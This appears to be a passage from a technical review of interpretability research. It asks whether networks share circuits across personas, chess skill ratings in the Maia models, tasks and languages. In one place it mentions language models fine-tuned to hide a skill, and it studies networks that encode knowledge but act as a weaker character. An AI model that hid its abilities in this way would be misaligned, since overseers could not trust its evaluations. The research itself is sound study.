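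Varma and colleagues found that the critical number of examples depended on the network's history, so they call the idea of a single threshold oversimplified. One network trained from scratch reached about 70% accuracy on about 2,000 examples, while networks that had already learned the general method kept that accuracy on 800 to 1,000. A network seems to need less data to keep a general circuit than to learn one, which is also a reason to expect post-training to reuse what pre-training built.

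Varma and colleagues acknowledge limits to their theory. Grokking sometimes happens without weight decay, though more slowly, so some other pressure must also favour general circuits. They also assume two clearly separate groups of circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises. A language model learns spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else at once, with circuits that form at many different speeds and vary in efficiency.

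### Characters whose answers conflict with everyone else's

Training can build a private pathway if the right answer for one character is wrong for the others. In the ten-character example, suppose nine characters need a total strength of 1 but the tenth needs 2. The shared pathway gets halfway to its final strength after about 2 units of time. The tenth character still has a large error, which no other character's examples can remove, so its private pathway keeps growing. That pathway gets halfway to its final strength after about 23 units, or about 230 if the tenth character spoke only one time in a hundred.

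The private pathway ends up with a strength of about 1, even though its character needs 2, because the shared pathway supplies the rest. The private pathway learns the difference between this character and the others. A conflict can therefore give a character its own pathway without duplicating the whole mechanism. For example, a pirate avoiding the navy needs different goals from a merchant captain, but can search for a route in the same way.

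Under the circuit-efficiency argument, a character with a conflicting rule also needs enough examples of its own to support that rule. If it has few, the network will tend to memorise them as exceptions. Training favours a separate general mechanism for a character only when the character has both a conflicting rule and plenty of data.

Characters differ mostly in their traits and seldom need different rules of arithmetic. A character who is supposed to be bad at something is an exception, because that character's most likely answer is wrong. Even so, the network might work out the right answer with shared circuits and then change it.

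### Tests in transformers

Transformers are a harder test of these ideas because they have no labelled routes and must learn their own gates. Experiments have tested parts of these ideas, though usually with tasks instead of characters.

Common structure speeds up learning in some transformers. *Task Diversity Shortens the ICL Plateau* (2024) describes models that learned tasks in context, that is, from examples in the prompt. A small GPT-2 model, trained from scratch to work out which of four words to select, made no progress for over 180,000 training steps. When training also included the two-word version of the task, this plateau lasted only 3,200 steps.

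Training data can also determine which of two mechanisms a transformer relies on. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) finds that transformers trained on a mixture of tasks learn two kinds of predictor, one based on the particular tasks seen in training and one that works for the whole family those tasks came from. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traces memorising and generalising to different circuits in small models, and finds that sufficiently diverse training data can allow a model to generalise perfectly. This resembles the 40% result, in that a network trained on too few examples of the common pattern is less likely to learn it.

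The mechanism a transformer learns fastest may not last. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes two strategies that both compete and cooperate inside the same model. The one learned faster fades as training continues, unless the training data removes the other's long-run advantage. Multilingual models shift towards sharing during training. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) reports that they begin pre-training with neurons specific to each language and later develop neurons that represent the same concept in several languages. A separate mechanism found early in training could therefore be temporary.

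*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) questions how far the grokking picture applies to reasoning. Its models followed the same reasoning paths whether or not they had grokked, and the circuits transferred only partly to new facts. The paper suggests that grokking connects memorised facts to circuits that already exist. The models shared parameters across layers, so the result may not hold for ordinary transformers.

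The best test of whether rare cases get separate machinery uses rare tokens. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) found a small group of neurons with an outsized influence on predicting them. But *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) and its companion *Distributed Specialization* (2025) found that such neurons are scattered through the layer, not grouped in a separate module, and that the model reaches them through the same attention patterns it uses for common tokens.

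In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, copy a token that had appeared earlier in the prompt, and varied only how common the tokens were. They extracted 75 circuits from tokens of different frequencies. In the largest model, two circuits from different frequency bands had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.366, meaning that about 37% of the connections found in either appeared in both. But two circuits from the same band overlapped by only 0.385, so most of the apparent difference between the circuits came from the extraction method.

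Makou and colleagues took the connections that seemed to belong to one frequency band, added them to the connections that every band used, and measured how much accuracy improved. The gain on other bands was 81% to 97% as large as the gain on the original band, depending on the model. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuit's performance. These results support sharing for rare inputs that need the same computation. They don't cover extremely rare inputs, because the main comparison left out the rarest tokens, and the four larger models could do the task well in every band. The method also tracked connections between whole components, so it would miss separate circuits within the same components.

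To check that their method could detect separate mechanisms, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on two conflicting rules. One cue told the model to copy a token from the prompt, and the other told it to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised mapping. In six trained models, ablation showed that the two rules relied on different groups of components, and the circuit method detected the difference. Conflicting rules can therefore produce separate mechanisms in a transformer. But copying and recalling are different computations, while two characters with different goals may still need the same computation to plan.

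A network can also keep one mechanism and learn when to use it, if training rewards that mechanism on some inputs and penalises it on others. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a four-layer transformer with 3.4 million parameters that could answer by retrieving a label from earlier in the prompt. When retrieval always gave the right answer in training, the model did not learn a gate to control when it retrieved. A gate formed only when the researchers made the answers unpredictable on prompts where no label recurred, so that retrieval there was penalised. For personas, the equivalent would be a skill that training rewards in most characters and penalises in one.

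## Chess models that play as weak and strong players

Some chess networks are trained to imitate human players rather than to win. Given a position and a rating, which measures a player's strength, they predict the move a player of that rating would make. Changing the rating changes the moves but not the weights, so each rating works like a character with a known level of skill. In the same position, the network may have to predict a blunder for a beginner and the best move for an expert.

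Under the race argument, separate pathways could form in this situation, because the right answer for one character is wrong for another and both have plenty of training examples. Chess results are also easier to check than results in language. A chess engine, which plays far better than any human, can grade every move, and simple rules can determine facts about a position, such as whether a knight attacks two pieces at once.

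### From nine networks to one

The earliest of these models had separate weights for each rating. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) trained nine networks called Maia, each for a different rating from 1100 to 1900, to predict the next human move.

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine separate Maia networks with one. It has 23.3 million weights, against about 92 million for the nine together, but it predicted 53.3% of human moves correctly, averaged over three groups of players, compared with 51.4% for the best single Maia network. Some of the gain came from more data, but a version trained on the same collection of games as the originals still reached 52.7%. The probability that the separate networks gave to the correct move rose steadily with rating in only about 1% of positions, compared with 27% for Maia-2.

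Maia-2 processes a position in three stages. Twelve convolutional blocks, of the kind that image-recognition networks use, turn the board into eight feature maps, which become the tokens for two transformer blocks. An output layer then scores every possible move. The rating enters only in the transformer blocks, through attention. A head sets its weights by matching a query from one token against keys from the others, and Maia-2 adds the ratings to the query:

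query = query from the position + (player's rating vector, opponent's rating vector) × learned weights

Each of the 11 rating bands, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, has its own learned vector of 128 numbers. The feature maps are the same for a beginner and an expert, but the heads can combine them differently.

This design uses most of the same network for every rating, so any mechanism used only for beginners would have to form in the last two blocks. The network keeps most of its accuracy without those blocks. Tang and colleagues trained a version that left them out and combined the rating with the position's features just before the output. It matched 51.8% of human moves, about one percentage point less than the full design trained on the same data.

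### What the network encodes when it blunders

A network that plays badly as a beginner might have less information about the position in its activations, or it might have the same information and use it differently. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested which of these happens in Maia-2. They ran positions through the network at all 11 ratings, with both players set to the same rating. They kept a position if the network chose a worse move at low ratings and switched to the engine's best move at some higher rating without ever switching back. They also required the move at the lowest rating to be a blunder, defined as a move that cuts the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. This left 1,147,280 positions.

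They then listed 172 concepts, each a yes-or-no fact about the current board that a rule can check. Of these, 128 are about single squares, such as whether the opponent's piece on e5 has more attackers than defenders. The rest include forks (one piece attacking two others), pins, open files and danger to the king. In 93.6% of the positions, the stronger settings correctly handled at least one concept that the weaker settings mishandled.

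Jiao and colleagues trained a linear probe for every concept and rating on the residual stream after each transformer block. The probes' accuracy averaged 96.0% after the first block and 95.9% after the second, compared with about 50% for guessing. Accuracy barely depended on the rating. The standard deviation of a concept's accuracy across the 11 ratings averaged 0.57 percentage points.

Because the researchers trained a separate probe for each rating, equal accuracy could still hide differences in how the model encodes these facts. They therefore tested each probe, without retraining it, on activations from the other ratings. Accuracy fell by only about 0.4 points on average. The drop grew with the distance between ratings, but probes trained at the highest rating still scored about 93% at the lowest. The model therefore encodes these facts in nearly the same way at every rating, with a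 small drift as skill changes.

Some of this stability comes from the design. The convolutional blocks process the board before the rating enters, and the transformer blocks add their output to a stream that already contains the result. A probe can still read a fact afterwards unless those blocks erase it. The probes show that Maia-2 can play as a beginner without losing the facts, but not whether training would have built separate fork detectors for beginners and experts if the design had allowed it, because the network may have detected the fork before the rating had any effect.

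Tang and colleagues had already run their own probes and found that accuracy varied with rating for some quantities. The probes recovered the overall evaluation of the position by Stockfish, a leading chess engine, more accurately at higher ratings. Accuracy showed no such trend for simpler facts, such as whether the player has two bishops or can capture the opponent's queen. An evaluation combines many facts into one judgement, so the model seems to represent the same facts at each rating but weigh them differently. Probes also recovered the evaluation less accurately after the transformer blocks than before them. Tang and colleagues suggest that this drop may be an adjustment for the imperfections of human players.

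### Recovering the strong move from a weak setting

If the information is still there at low ratings, a small change to the network might be enough to make it play the better move. Jiao and colleagues froze everything except the output layer, which has 8.2% of the weights, and retrained that layer to choose the best move at every rating. They trained a separate output layer for each of the 71 concepts that had enough positions.

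They also tried steering Maia-2 without retraining it. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of the MLP in the second transformer block, picked the features that best indicated the relevant concept, and amplified them. As a control, they amplified randomly chosen features in the same way. The table gives the share of held-out positions in which the network chose the best move.

| Rating setting | Original network | Random steering | Concept steering | Retrained output layer |
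|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The retrained layers closed most of the gap between weak and strong settings. They worked almost as well when Jiao and colleagues trained them only on activations from the highest rating, reaching 80.0% in the lowest band. An output layer could therefore decode the strong move from a beginner's activations without having been trained on any. Steering closed less of the gap but did far better than the random control. It changed the accuracy of the concept probes by less than one point.

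The way Jiao and colleagues chose positions makes the gap look larger than it would be in ordinary play. They kept only positions where Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating and is right at the highest, so any correct answers in the 14.4% must come from the second-lowest rating. The retrained layers learned to reproduce moves that Maia-2 already finds at its highest rating, so the result isn't evidence that the network has any skill beyond that level. It also doesn't cover positions that the network gets wrong at every rating.

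Both interventions also gave the network some help, because the researchers chose which concept to act on. For example, the layer for under-defended pieces on e5 was trained and tested only on positions where there is such a piece and the best move deals with it, usually by capturing on e5. The layer could therefore improve its score by learning to prefer captures on e5. Choosing the right capture would still require information from the activations, but part of the gain might come from this preference. On other concepts, the layers did worse on average than the original output layer at every band from 1200 up. Jiao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the layers learned to use particular concepts and had not become better at chess in general. A layer that always preferred captures on e5 would also be expected to do worse on other concepts.

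A chess position contains dozens of true facts, and much of a player's skill is recognising which one matters. A beginner who is told "look at e5" will often find the capture too. The experiment therefore supports the idea that weak settings choose badly among facts they encode, but 82.8% probably overstates how much of the strong player's move choice is ready to use in a weak player's activations.

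The difference between weak and strong play in Maia-2 must arise in the transformer blocks, because the output layer that follows them is the same at every rating and does not receive the rating directly. As Jiao and colleagues point out, the success of a retrained output layer therefore does not show where the weak play originates. Similarly, when a language model has been fine-tuned to hide a skill, an intervention that restores the skill does not necessarily act on the part that hid it.

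### Heads that contribute more to strong play

Maia-3 is a better test of where the adaptation happens, because its design doesn't shield any layer from the rating. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, gave the network one token for each of the 64 squares and attached both players' ratings to every token at the input. They compute the vector for a rating k from two learned vectors, one weak and one strong:

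rating vector = (1 − k/5000) × weak vector + (k/5000) × strong vector

The model represents a player rated 1000 as a mix of 80% weak vector and 20% strong vector. Monroe and colleagues trained versions with 5, 23 and 79 million weights. The largest matched 57.1% of human moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 on the same test set.

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied the 23-million-weight version, which has eight layers of 16 attention heads. He ablated each of the 128 heads in turn, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured how much this changed a particular move's logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability. He started with forks that attack the king and queen at once, and collected 500 for each of four forking pieces (pawn, knight, bishop and rook).

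To summarise where in the network the important heads were, he calculated a centre of mass:

centre of mass = sum of (layer number × size of each head's effect) ÷ sum of the sizes of all the effects

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that only two heads matter. Ablating one in layer 2 changes the score by 0.6, and ablating one in layer 5 changes it by 0.2. The centre of mass is (2 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.2) ÷ 0.8, or 2.75. If the layer 5 head's effect grows to 1.0 at a higher rating, the centre moves to about 3.9, even though the layer 2 head's effect is unchanged.

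Litman found a shift of this kind. Between ratings 700 and 2500, the centre moved 0.52 layers deeper for pawn and rook forks, 0.55 for bishop forks and 0.88 for knight forks. For all four pieces, it moved deeper at each of the 18 steps between ratings. These figures come from positions where the fork was the network's first choice at every rating, so the heads' contribution changed even though the chosen move stayed the same.

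Most of the change happens among weak players. For knight forks, about 0.50 of the 0.88-layer change came between ratings of 700 and 1100, and the last step, from 2400 to 2500, added only 0.013 layers. Maia-2's lowest rating band covers everyone below 1100, so Jiao and colleagues may have missed the range where the mechanism changes most. The two rating scales differ slightly, though, because Maia-2 learned from games with longer time limits, which Lichess, the website that supplied the games, rates separately.

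A few heads account for much of the shift. For knight forks, head 2 in layer 5 and head 12 in layer 7 (counting layers from 0) had four to eight times as much effect at 2500 as at 700. At 2500, they accounted for 30% of the total effect of all heads. The layer 5 head attends in the pattern of a knight's move, often from a valuable piece to a square where a knight would fork it. Head 8 in layer 2, by contrast, contributed about the same amount at every rating, between 0.5 and 0.75 points of score for each of the four pieces. It attends from a square to valuable pieces roughly on a diagonal from it.

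Like forks, quiet moves, which create no threat, came to depend on deeper heads as the rating rose. So did blunders, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, even though the network was less likely to play them at higher ratings. Litman uses the blunder result to answer the objection that depth only tracks the network's confidence in a move. Across all the knight-fork positions, the shift toward deeper heads was 0.85 layers for the fork and 0.34 for the network's best other move. About 40% of the fork's shift is therefore a general change in how the network works at higher ratings, and the rest is specific to the fork.

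He also checked the result without ablation, using the logit lens, which applies the network's output layer to activations partway through the network. The score of a fork reached 75% of its final value later in the network at higher ratings than at lower ones. This check avoids some problems with ablation, such as backup heads, but it detects only information in a form the output layer can read.

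Litman's earlier work shows that a head's effect on one tactic can be misleading about what the head does. In *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* (2026), he returned to a head in the 5-million-weight model that had looked like a fork detector. Ablating it lowered the score of knight forks by an average of 2.78, while ablating any other head in its layer changed the score by at most 0.14. But the same ablation hardly changed the score of pawn forks. Further tests showed that the head mostly supports knight moves that create real threats and lowers the scores of pointless ones. The heads that matter more at high ratings could also do something different from what their effect on forks suggests.

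### Shared facts, unequal use

Jiao and colleagues used probes, which measure what the network encodes, and found nearly the same information at every rating. Litman used ablation, which measures what the network uses, and found that strong players depend on heads that weak players hardly use. Both findings can be true, because the network can encode the positions of the knight, the king and the queen at every rating while the heads that turn those facts into support for a fork contribute more at 2500 than at 700.

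Jiao and colleagues kept positions where the move changes with rating, while Litman's main results come from positions where it stays the same. Neither ran the other's test, so Maia-3 could still encode fewer facts at low ratings, or Maia-2 could have no deep heads of this kind. Maia-2 has only two transformer blocks, so it has little depth in which a shift could happen.

The results fit a shared core, from which each rating selects heads, better than they fit separate circuits owned by each player. Ablating the layer 2 head hurts performance on the fork by about the same amount at every rating. Ablating the layer 5 head hurts it much more at high ratings, but also hurts it somewhat at low ones. The deeper head is therefore partly specific to strong players, but a strict ownership claim would need a double dissociation, with another head that only weak players depend on. The heads that Litman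 describes in detail either contribute about equally at all ratings or contribute more as rating rises. He suggests that higher ratings probably rely more on deeper, specialised heads rather than on wholly new circuits.

Full sharing doesn't fit well either, because the heads' contributions change steadily with skill. Training seems to have produced some circuitry that is still present when the model plays as a weak player but is useful mainly when it plays as a strong one.

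### Look-ahead

None of the 172 concepts requires thinking about future moves. A rule can detect a pin from the current position, but planning means working out what the opponent will do next, and a weak player might lack that ability even if it has every fact about the board. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

Other chess networks do look ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, which trains by playing against itself and takes no rating as input. The study used activation patching, one square at a time, on puzzles with one clearly winning line. Patching the square where the third move would land reduced the network's performance unusually strongly, so the network was using information about a future move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends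 this to the fifth and seventh moves, though the effect depends heavily on the type of puzzle, and the seventh seems to be near the limit.

Leela also sometimes finds the right answer and then plays something else. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the logit lens to Leela and collected 8,648 puzzles that it solved in a middle layer but got wrong in its final output. The tests from the earlier study showed that look-ahead was working normally on these puzzles. In 97.0% of them, the part of the network that estimates the chance of winning rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move Leela played. The later layers increasingly favoured safe moves, and the winning move was often a sacrifice. When the researchers steered the network away from this preference for safety, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

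This is the closest evidence that a network can complete a piece of planning and then fail to act on it, as selection would require a weak character to do. But Leela wasn't instructed to play a weak character, and its mistakes come from a habit that works well in most positions. So this doesn't show that Maia looks ahead equally far at every rating and then discards the result when it plays as a beginner.

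Litman compared puzzles that require checkmate in one, two and three moves, and measured how much further the solution shifted into deeper layers than the best other move did as the rating rose. The differences were 0.15, 0.10 and 0.12 layers, with overlapping margins of error, so the shift to deeper heads doesn't seem to grow with the number of moves the player has to calculate. It was larger for particular patterns, such as a checkmate by a knight (0.30) or an attack revealed by moving another piece out of the way (0.28). These results hint that the deeper heads mostly recognise patterns, but a test on puzzles can't rule out that strong settings also calculate further in ways that attention heads alone don't reveal.

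### How far a rating resembles a character

Chess ratings lie on a single scale, unlike the characters a language model plays. Maia-3 builds this in by representing each rating as a mixture of the same two vectors, which encourages a smooth change from weak to strong play. Maia-2 learns a separate vector for each rating band, so it could have treated neighbouring ratings as unrelated, but its probes still transferred best between nearby ones. A pirate and an assistant differ in vocabulary, goals and knowledge, with no natural order between them, so switching between them could require a larger change in mechanism than switching between any two chess ratings.

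The Maia networks also receive the rating as an input, whereas a language model usually has to work out from the text who is speaking. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small language models, with 25 and 50 million weights, to predict the next character in the written records of 16 million games, without giving them the players' ratings. A probe on the larger model could still tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on the same network with random weights. The model had learned to estimate skill because skill helps to predict the next move.

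Karvonen then subtracted the model's average activations in games between weak players from those in games between strong players to get a direction for skill. In games from the normal starting position, adding this direction raised the larger model's win rate against Stockfish's weakest setting only from 69.6% to 72.3%, but in games that began with 20 random moves, it raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. He suggests that after such an opening the model predicts the moves of weak players, because strong players wouldn't have reached such a position. This resembles the case of Alice and Bob, where the network has the information but produces the words of a character who lacks it. The small gain in normal games suggests that the model had little unused skill when nothing in the earlier moves pointed to a weak player.

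All of these networks are small. The Maia and Karvonen models have between 5 and 79 million weights, while a modern language model has billions. A small network can fit fewer separate circuits, so it is more likely to share them between weak and strong players. Litman reports that early results in the 5- and 79-million-weight versions of Maia-3 point the same way as those in the 23-million-weight version. If larger networks tended to build separate mechanisms for weak and strong players, the 79-million-weight version would be the natural place to look first, though it is still far smaller than a language model with ample room for separate circuits.

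## Do different tasks and languages use the same circuits

The chess networks share much of their circuitry between weak and strong play, but they only play chess. A language model adds numbers, answers science questions and writes in French. If even these tasks use the same components, we learn little about characters in particular from finding that the pirate and the assistant share components.

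Early evidence suggested that different tasks reuse circuits. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In one, the model has to complete a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Anna gave a book to" with "Tom". In the other, it has to name the colour of one object in a list. The two circuits shared about 78% of their attention heads, and when the researchers intervened on heads in the colour task, later heads responded as expected from the name task's circuit.

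Both tasks require picking one word out of the prompt and ignoring similar ones, so they could plausibly share a method. But some of the shared heads might be ones used in every task. To find out, researchers have to include tasks that are unrelated to each other.

### How to extract a circuit for a task

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, did this with six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the name task above, a multiple-choice question about colours mentioned in a passage, and the easy and hard halves of ARC, a set of school science questions. Their five main models, which have 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, are Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3 4B.

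They paired each prompt with an altered copy that has a different answer. In a logic problem, for example, they might change an "or" to an "and". Patching every unit separately would take too long, so they estimated the effect of each one from the two prompts:

estimated effect = (change in the unit's activation between the prompts) × (how fast the right answer's log-probability changes with that activation)

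They used two versions of this estimate. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the second factor over five points between the two prompts, because its value at a single point can be misleadingly small. Relevance patching (RelP) calculates the second factor with modified rules for passing gradients back through the network.

For each of 1,000 prompts, they kept the 10% of units with the largest estimated effects. A task's circuit consists of the units kept for at least half of its prompts. They did this once with components as the units (234 to 1,188 per model) and once with single MLP neurons (about 229,000 to 350,000 per model).

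Three measurements describe each circuit. Reuse is the average share of a single prompt's list that the task's circuit covers. Necessity is how much more accuracy the model loses from ablating the circuit than from ablating randomly chosen units of the same number and type, as a fraction of its normal accuracy. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses from ablating its own circuit, minus its average loss from ablating the other five tasks' circuits.

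| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap, in percentage points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

### Components recur but serve every task

Different prompts for the same task use much the same components, but so do different tasks. Ablating the addition circuit hurts addition, but on average, ablating another task's circuit hurts a task almost as much as ablating its own. The gap is 5.4 points under RelP, and it comes from the two Gemma models, where it is about 13 points. In the other three models, it lies between −1.0 and 1.1. Replacing activations with their averages instead of zeros barely changes the results.

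The overlap is high mainly because these circuits contain so many MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and they fill nearly all of the 24 places in the top 10% of its components ranked by EAP-IG. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 22, so their Jaccard overlap is at least about 0.85 whatever the tasks are. In the Gemma models, Boolean logic and the name task had identical circuits. Circuits this large also leave too few MLP blocks outside them for a fully matched random control, so the necessity figures for these models need some caution.

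In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. The other three were attention heads with general functions. One put most of its attention on the marker that opens the text, which is common when there is no useful information for a head to copy. Another attended to the tokens containing the problem's content, with 34% of its attention on the digits in addition and 47% on the names in the name task. A head like this would almost certainly appear in a planning circuit for both the pirate and the assistant, but that would not show that they plan the same way.

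Li and Subramani also looked for components that belong to one task alone. They kept only the components that appeared for every prompt, then split each pair of circuits into a common part and the parts unique to each task. Ablating the common part did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the components unique to addition removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Addition was the only one of the six tasks that relied heavily on components that mattered much less to the others.

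### Neurons are specific but change from prompt to prompt

Single neurons show the opposite pattern. Ablating a task's own neurons lowers performance on that task by 27 to 29 points more than ablating another task's neurons, and circuits for different tasks hardly overlap, except for the two halves of ARC. But only about 4% of the neurons listed for any one prompt recur across the task's prompts. This is still more than chance, since neurons chosen at random would almost never appear for half of the prompts.

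Li and Subramani tried sparse autoencoder features only in Gemma 2 2B, where the results were similar. Circuits made of features were about as specific as those made of neurons but had a tenth as many units, and reuse averaged 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons. Results on the name task suggest why reuse is so low. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across the task's prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating the most important features for each prompt made the right name far less likely. The researchers conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ from prompt to prompt.

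Some of the specificity at this level may therefore come from the subject matter of the prompts. An addition problem contains digits and a logic problem contains truth values, so some of the neurons that matter for one task may be responding to its vocabulary. The same would happen if a researcher gave the pirate a problem about reefs and the assistant a problem about motorways. To compare the two characters, the researcher would have to give them the same problem in nearly the same words.

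Whether two tasks share a circuit thus depends on the size of the unit. Almost any two tasks share a circuit when the units are whole components, but almost no two do when the units are neurons. Even two prompts from the same task use somewhat different neurons. None of the six tasks takes several steps or requires a long answer, so the pattern could be different for planning.

### Why low overlap needs a baseline

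An overlap of 0.25 between a circuit extracted from the pirate's answers and one extracted from the assistant's is evidence for separate circuits only if circuits overlap much more when nothing but the sample or the method differs. Li and Subramani's two methods, applied to the same model and the same task, produced component circuits with an average overlap of only 0.23. Two different tasks analysed with EAP-IG overlapped by 0.56. A researcher who used one method for the pirate and another for the assistant could therefore find less overlap between the two characters than a single method would show between tasks as different as addition and a science quiz.

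The remedy is to measure the same thing within one condition. The researcher splits the assistant's prompts into two random halves, extracts a circuit from each with the same method, and calculates their overlap. With made-up numbers, say the network has 1,000 components and every circuit contains 100 of them:

| Pair of circuits | Components in common | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Two random sets | 10 | 0.05 |
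| Pirate and assistant | 40 | 0.25 |
| Two halves of the assistant's prompts, noisy method | 44 | 0.28 |
| Two halves of the assistant's prompts, stable method | 90 | 0.82 |

With the noisy method, the pirate's circuit overlaps the assistant's almost as much as two circuits found for the assistant overlap each other, so the low overlap of 0.25 is not evidence of separate circuits. The same overlap would be a real difference if the method were stable. Makou and colleagues made this check for common and rare tokens.

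The random row matters too, because overlap can be high for uninteresting reasons. The random sets in the table were drawn without regard to component type. If both circuits consist mainly of MLP blocks, a fair random set must contain as many MLP blocks, and in Gemma 2 2B two such sets would nearly coincide.

Baselines also shift during training. Li and Subramani followed a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, through pre-training and counted only components that recurred in at least 95% of a task's prompts. These made up 44–67% of a prompt's list within the first 32 billion tokens, after which the share fell steeply. The measured overlap between two tasks' circuits could therefore fall during training because each circuit became less consistent across prompts, even if the tasks shared as much as before. The same precautions apply to the search for persona circuits, which also ranks units and compares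 the resulting sets.

### Languages as a test of the capacity argument

Li and Subramani suggest that models larger than theirs might have the capacity to give every task its own stable circuit. Comparing languages is one way to test this idea, because researchers have done it in models of many sizes. Languages are also a reasonable stand-in for characters. The same question in French and in Chinese needs the same facts and reasoning but different words, much as the same route problem does for the pirate and the assistant.

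In *Identifying Necessary Elements for BERT's Multilinguality*, Dufter and Schütze (2020) hypothesised that BERT, an early language model from Google, could model each language separately if it had far more parameters than it needed, while a small BERT would have to use its parameters efficiently. If a shortage of parameters is the only reason languages share them, larger models should share less.

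*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku used some of the same features when asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features the researchers had labelled as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to stay in the simplified circuit for all three.

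The researchers then edited one part of the computation at a time. When they suppressed the features for "opposite" and inserted the features for "synonym" from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the right language each time, although the inserted features had to be about four times as strong as usual. Inserting the features for "hot" in place of "small" produced the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. Replacing the features that track the language of the text changed only the language of the answer. These results are close to what the selection hypothesis predicts for personas.

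To compare models, the researchers translated paragraphs on many topics and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. They calculated the Jaccard overlap between translations, using pairs of unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were more often shared between languages. Overlap was higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that the proportion of shared features in Haiku is more than twice that in the smaller model.

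This comparison involves only two models, and the researchers had to extract features from each separately, so part of the difference could come from the extraction. Their baseline measures the overlap between unrelated texts, but they did not report the overlap between two English paraphrases of the same paragraph, which would show how high the overlap can get. If Haiku's features are more abstract in general, paraphrases would also overlap more in Haiku, and the gain would not be specific to languages.

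### Evidence that larger models separate languages

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, looked for neurons that respond to one language and ignore the rest. For each neuron they measured the probability that it is active on text in each of seven languages, scaled the probabilities p₁ to p₇ so that they add up to 1, and calculated their entropy:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + ... + p₇ log p₇)

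With natural logarithms, a neuron that responds only to French scores 0, one that responds equally to French and Spanish scores 0.69, and one that responds equally to all seven languages scores 1.95. Tang and colleagues took the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores and left out those rarely active in any language.

In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, switching off the Chinese neurons lowered GPT-4's rating of the model's Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46 out of 10, while switching off random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. But switching off the French neurons hurt Spanish as well as French, lowering the rating of French answers from 4.19 to 2.50 and of Spanish answers from 3.51 to 2.29.

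Tang and colleagues compared Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and noticed that neurons in the larger models tended to specialise in a single language. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Anthropic result, because Tang's method always selects the most selective 1% of neurons, however many languages the other 99% serve. It can show that a larger model's most selective neurons are more selective, but not that the model shares less overall. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) adds that the method can also select a neuron that several languages share, and then counts it as specific to each of them.

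The location of these neurons also fits Anthropic's account. In the largest Llama 2 model, about 7,000 of the roughly 23,000 neurons were in the second layer, and more than 1,000 were in each of the last four. Layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each. Tang and colleagues suggest that the early neurons convert each language into a common representation and the late ones convert it back into words.

Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025) present a stronger challenge in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*. They gave multiple-choice questions in many languages to Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion. They used the logit lens to see whether the middle layers favoured the answer in English or in the language of the question. The smaller models mostly passed through a stage that favoured English, while the larger ones tended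 to favour the language of the question. The larger models were more accurate but little better at giving the same answer to the same question in different languages.

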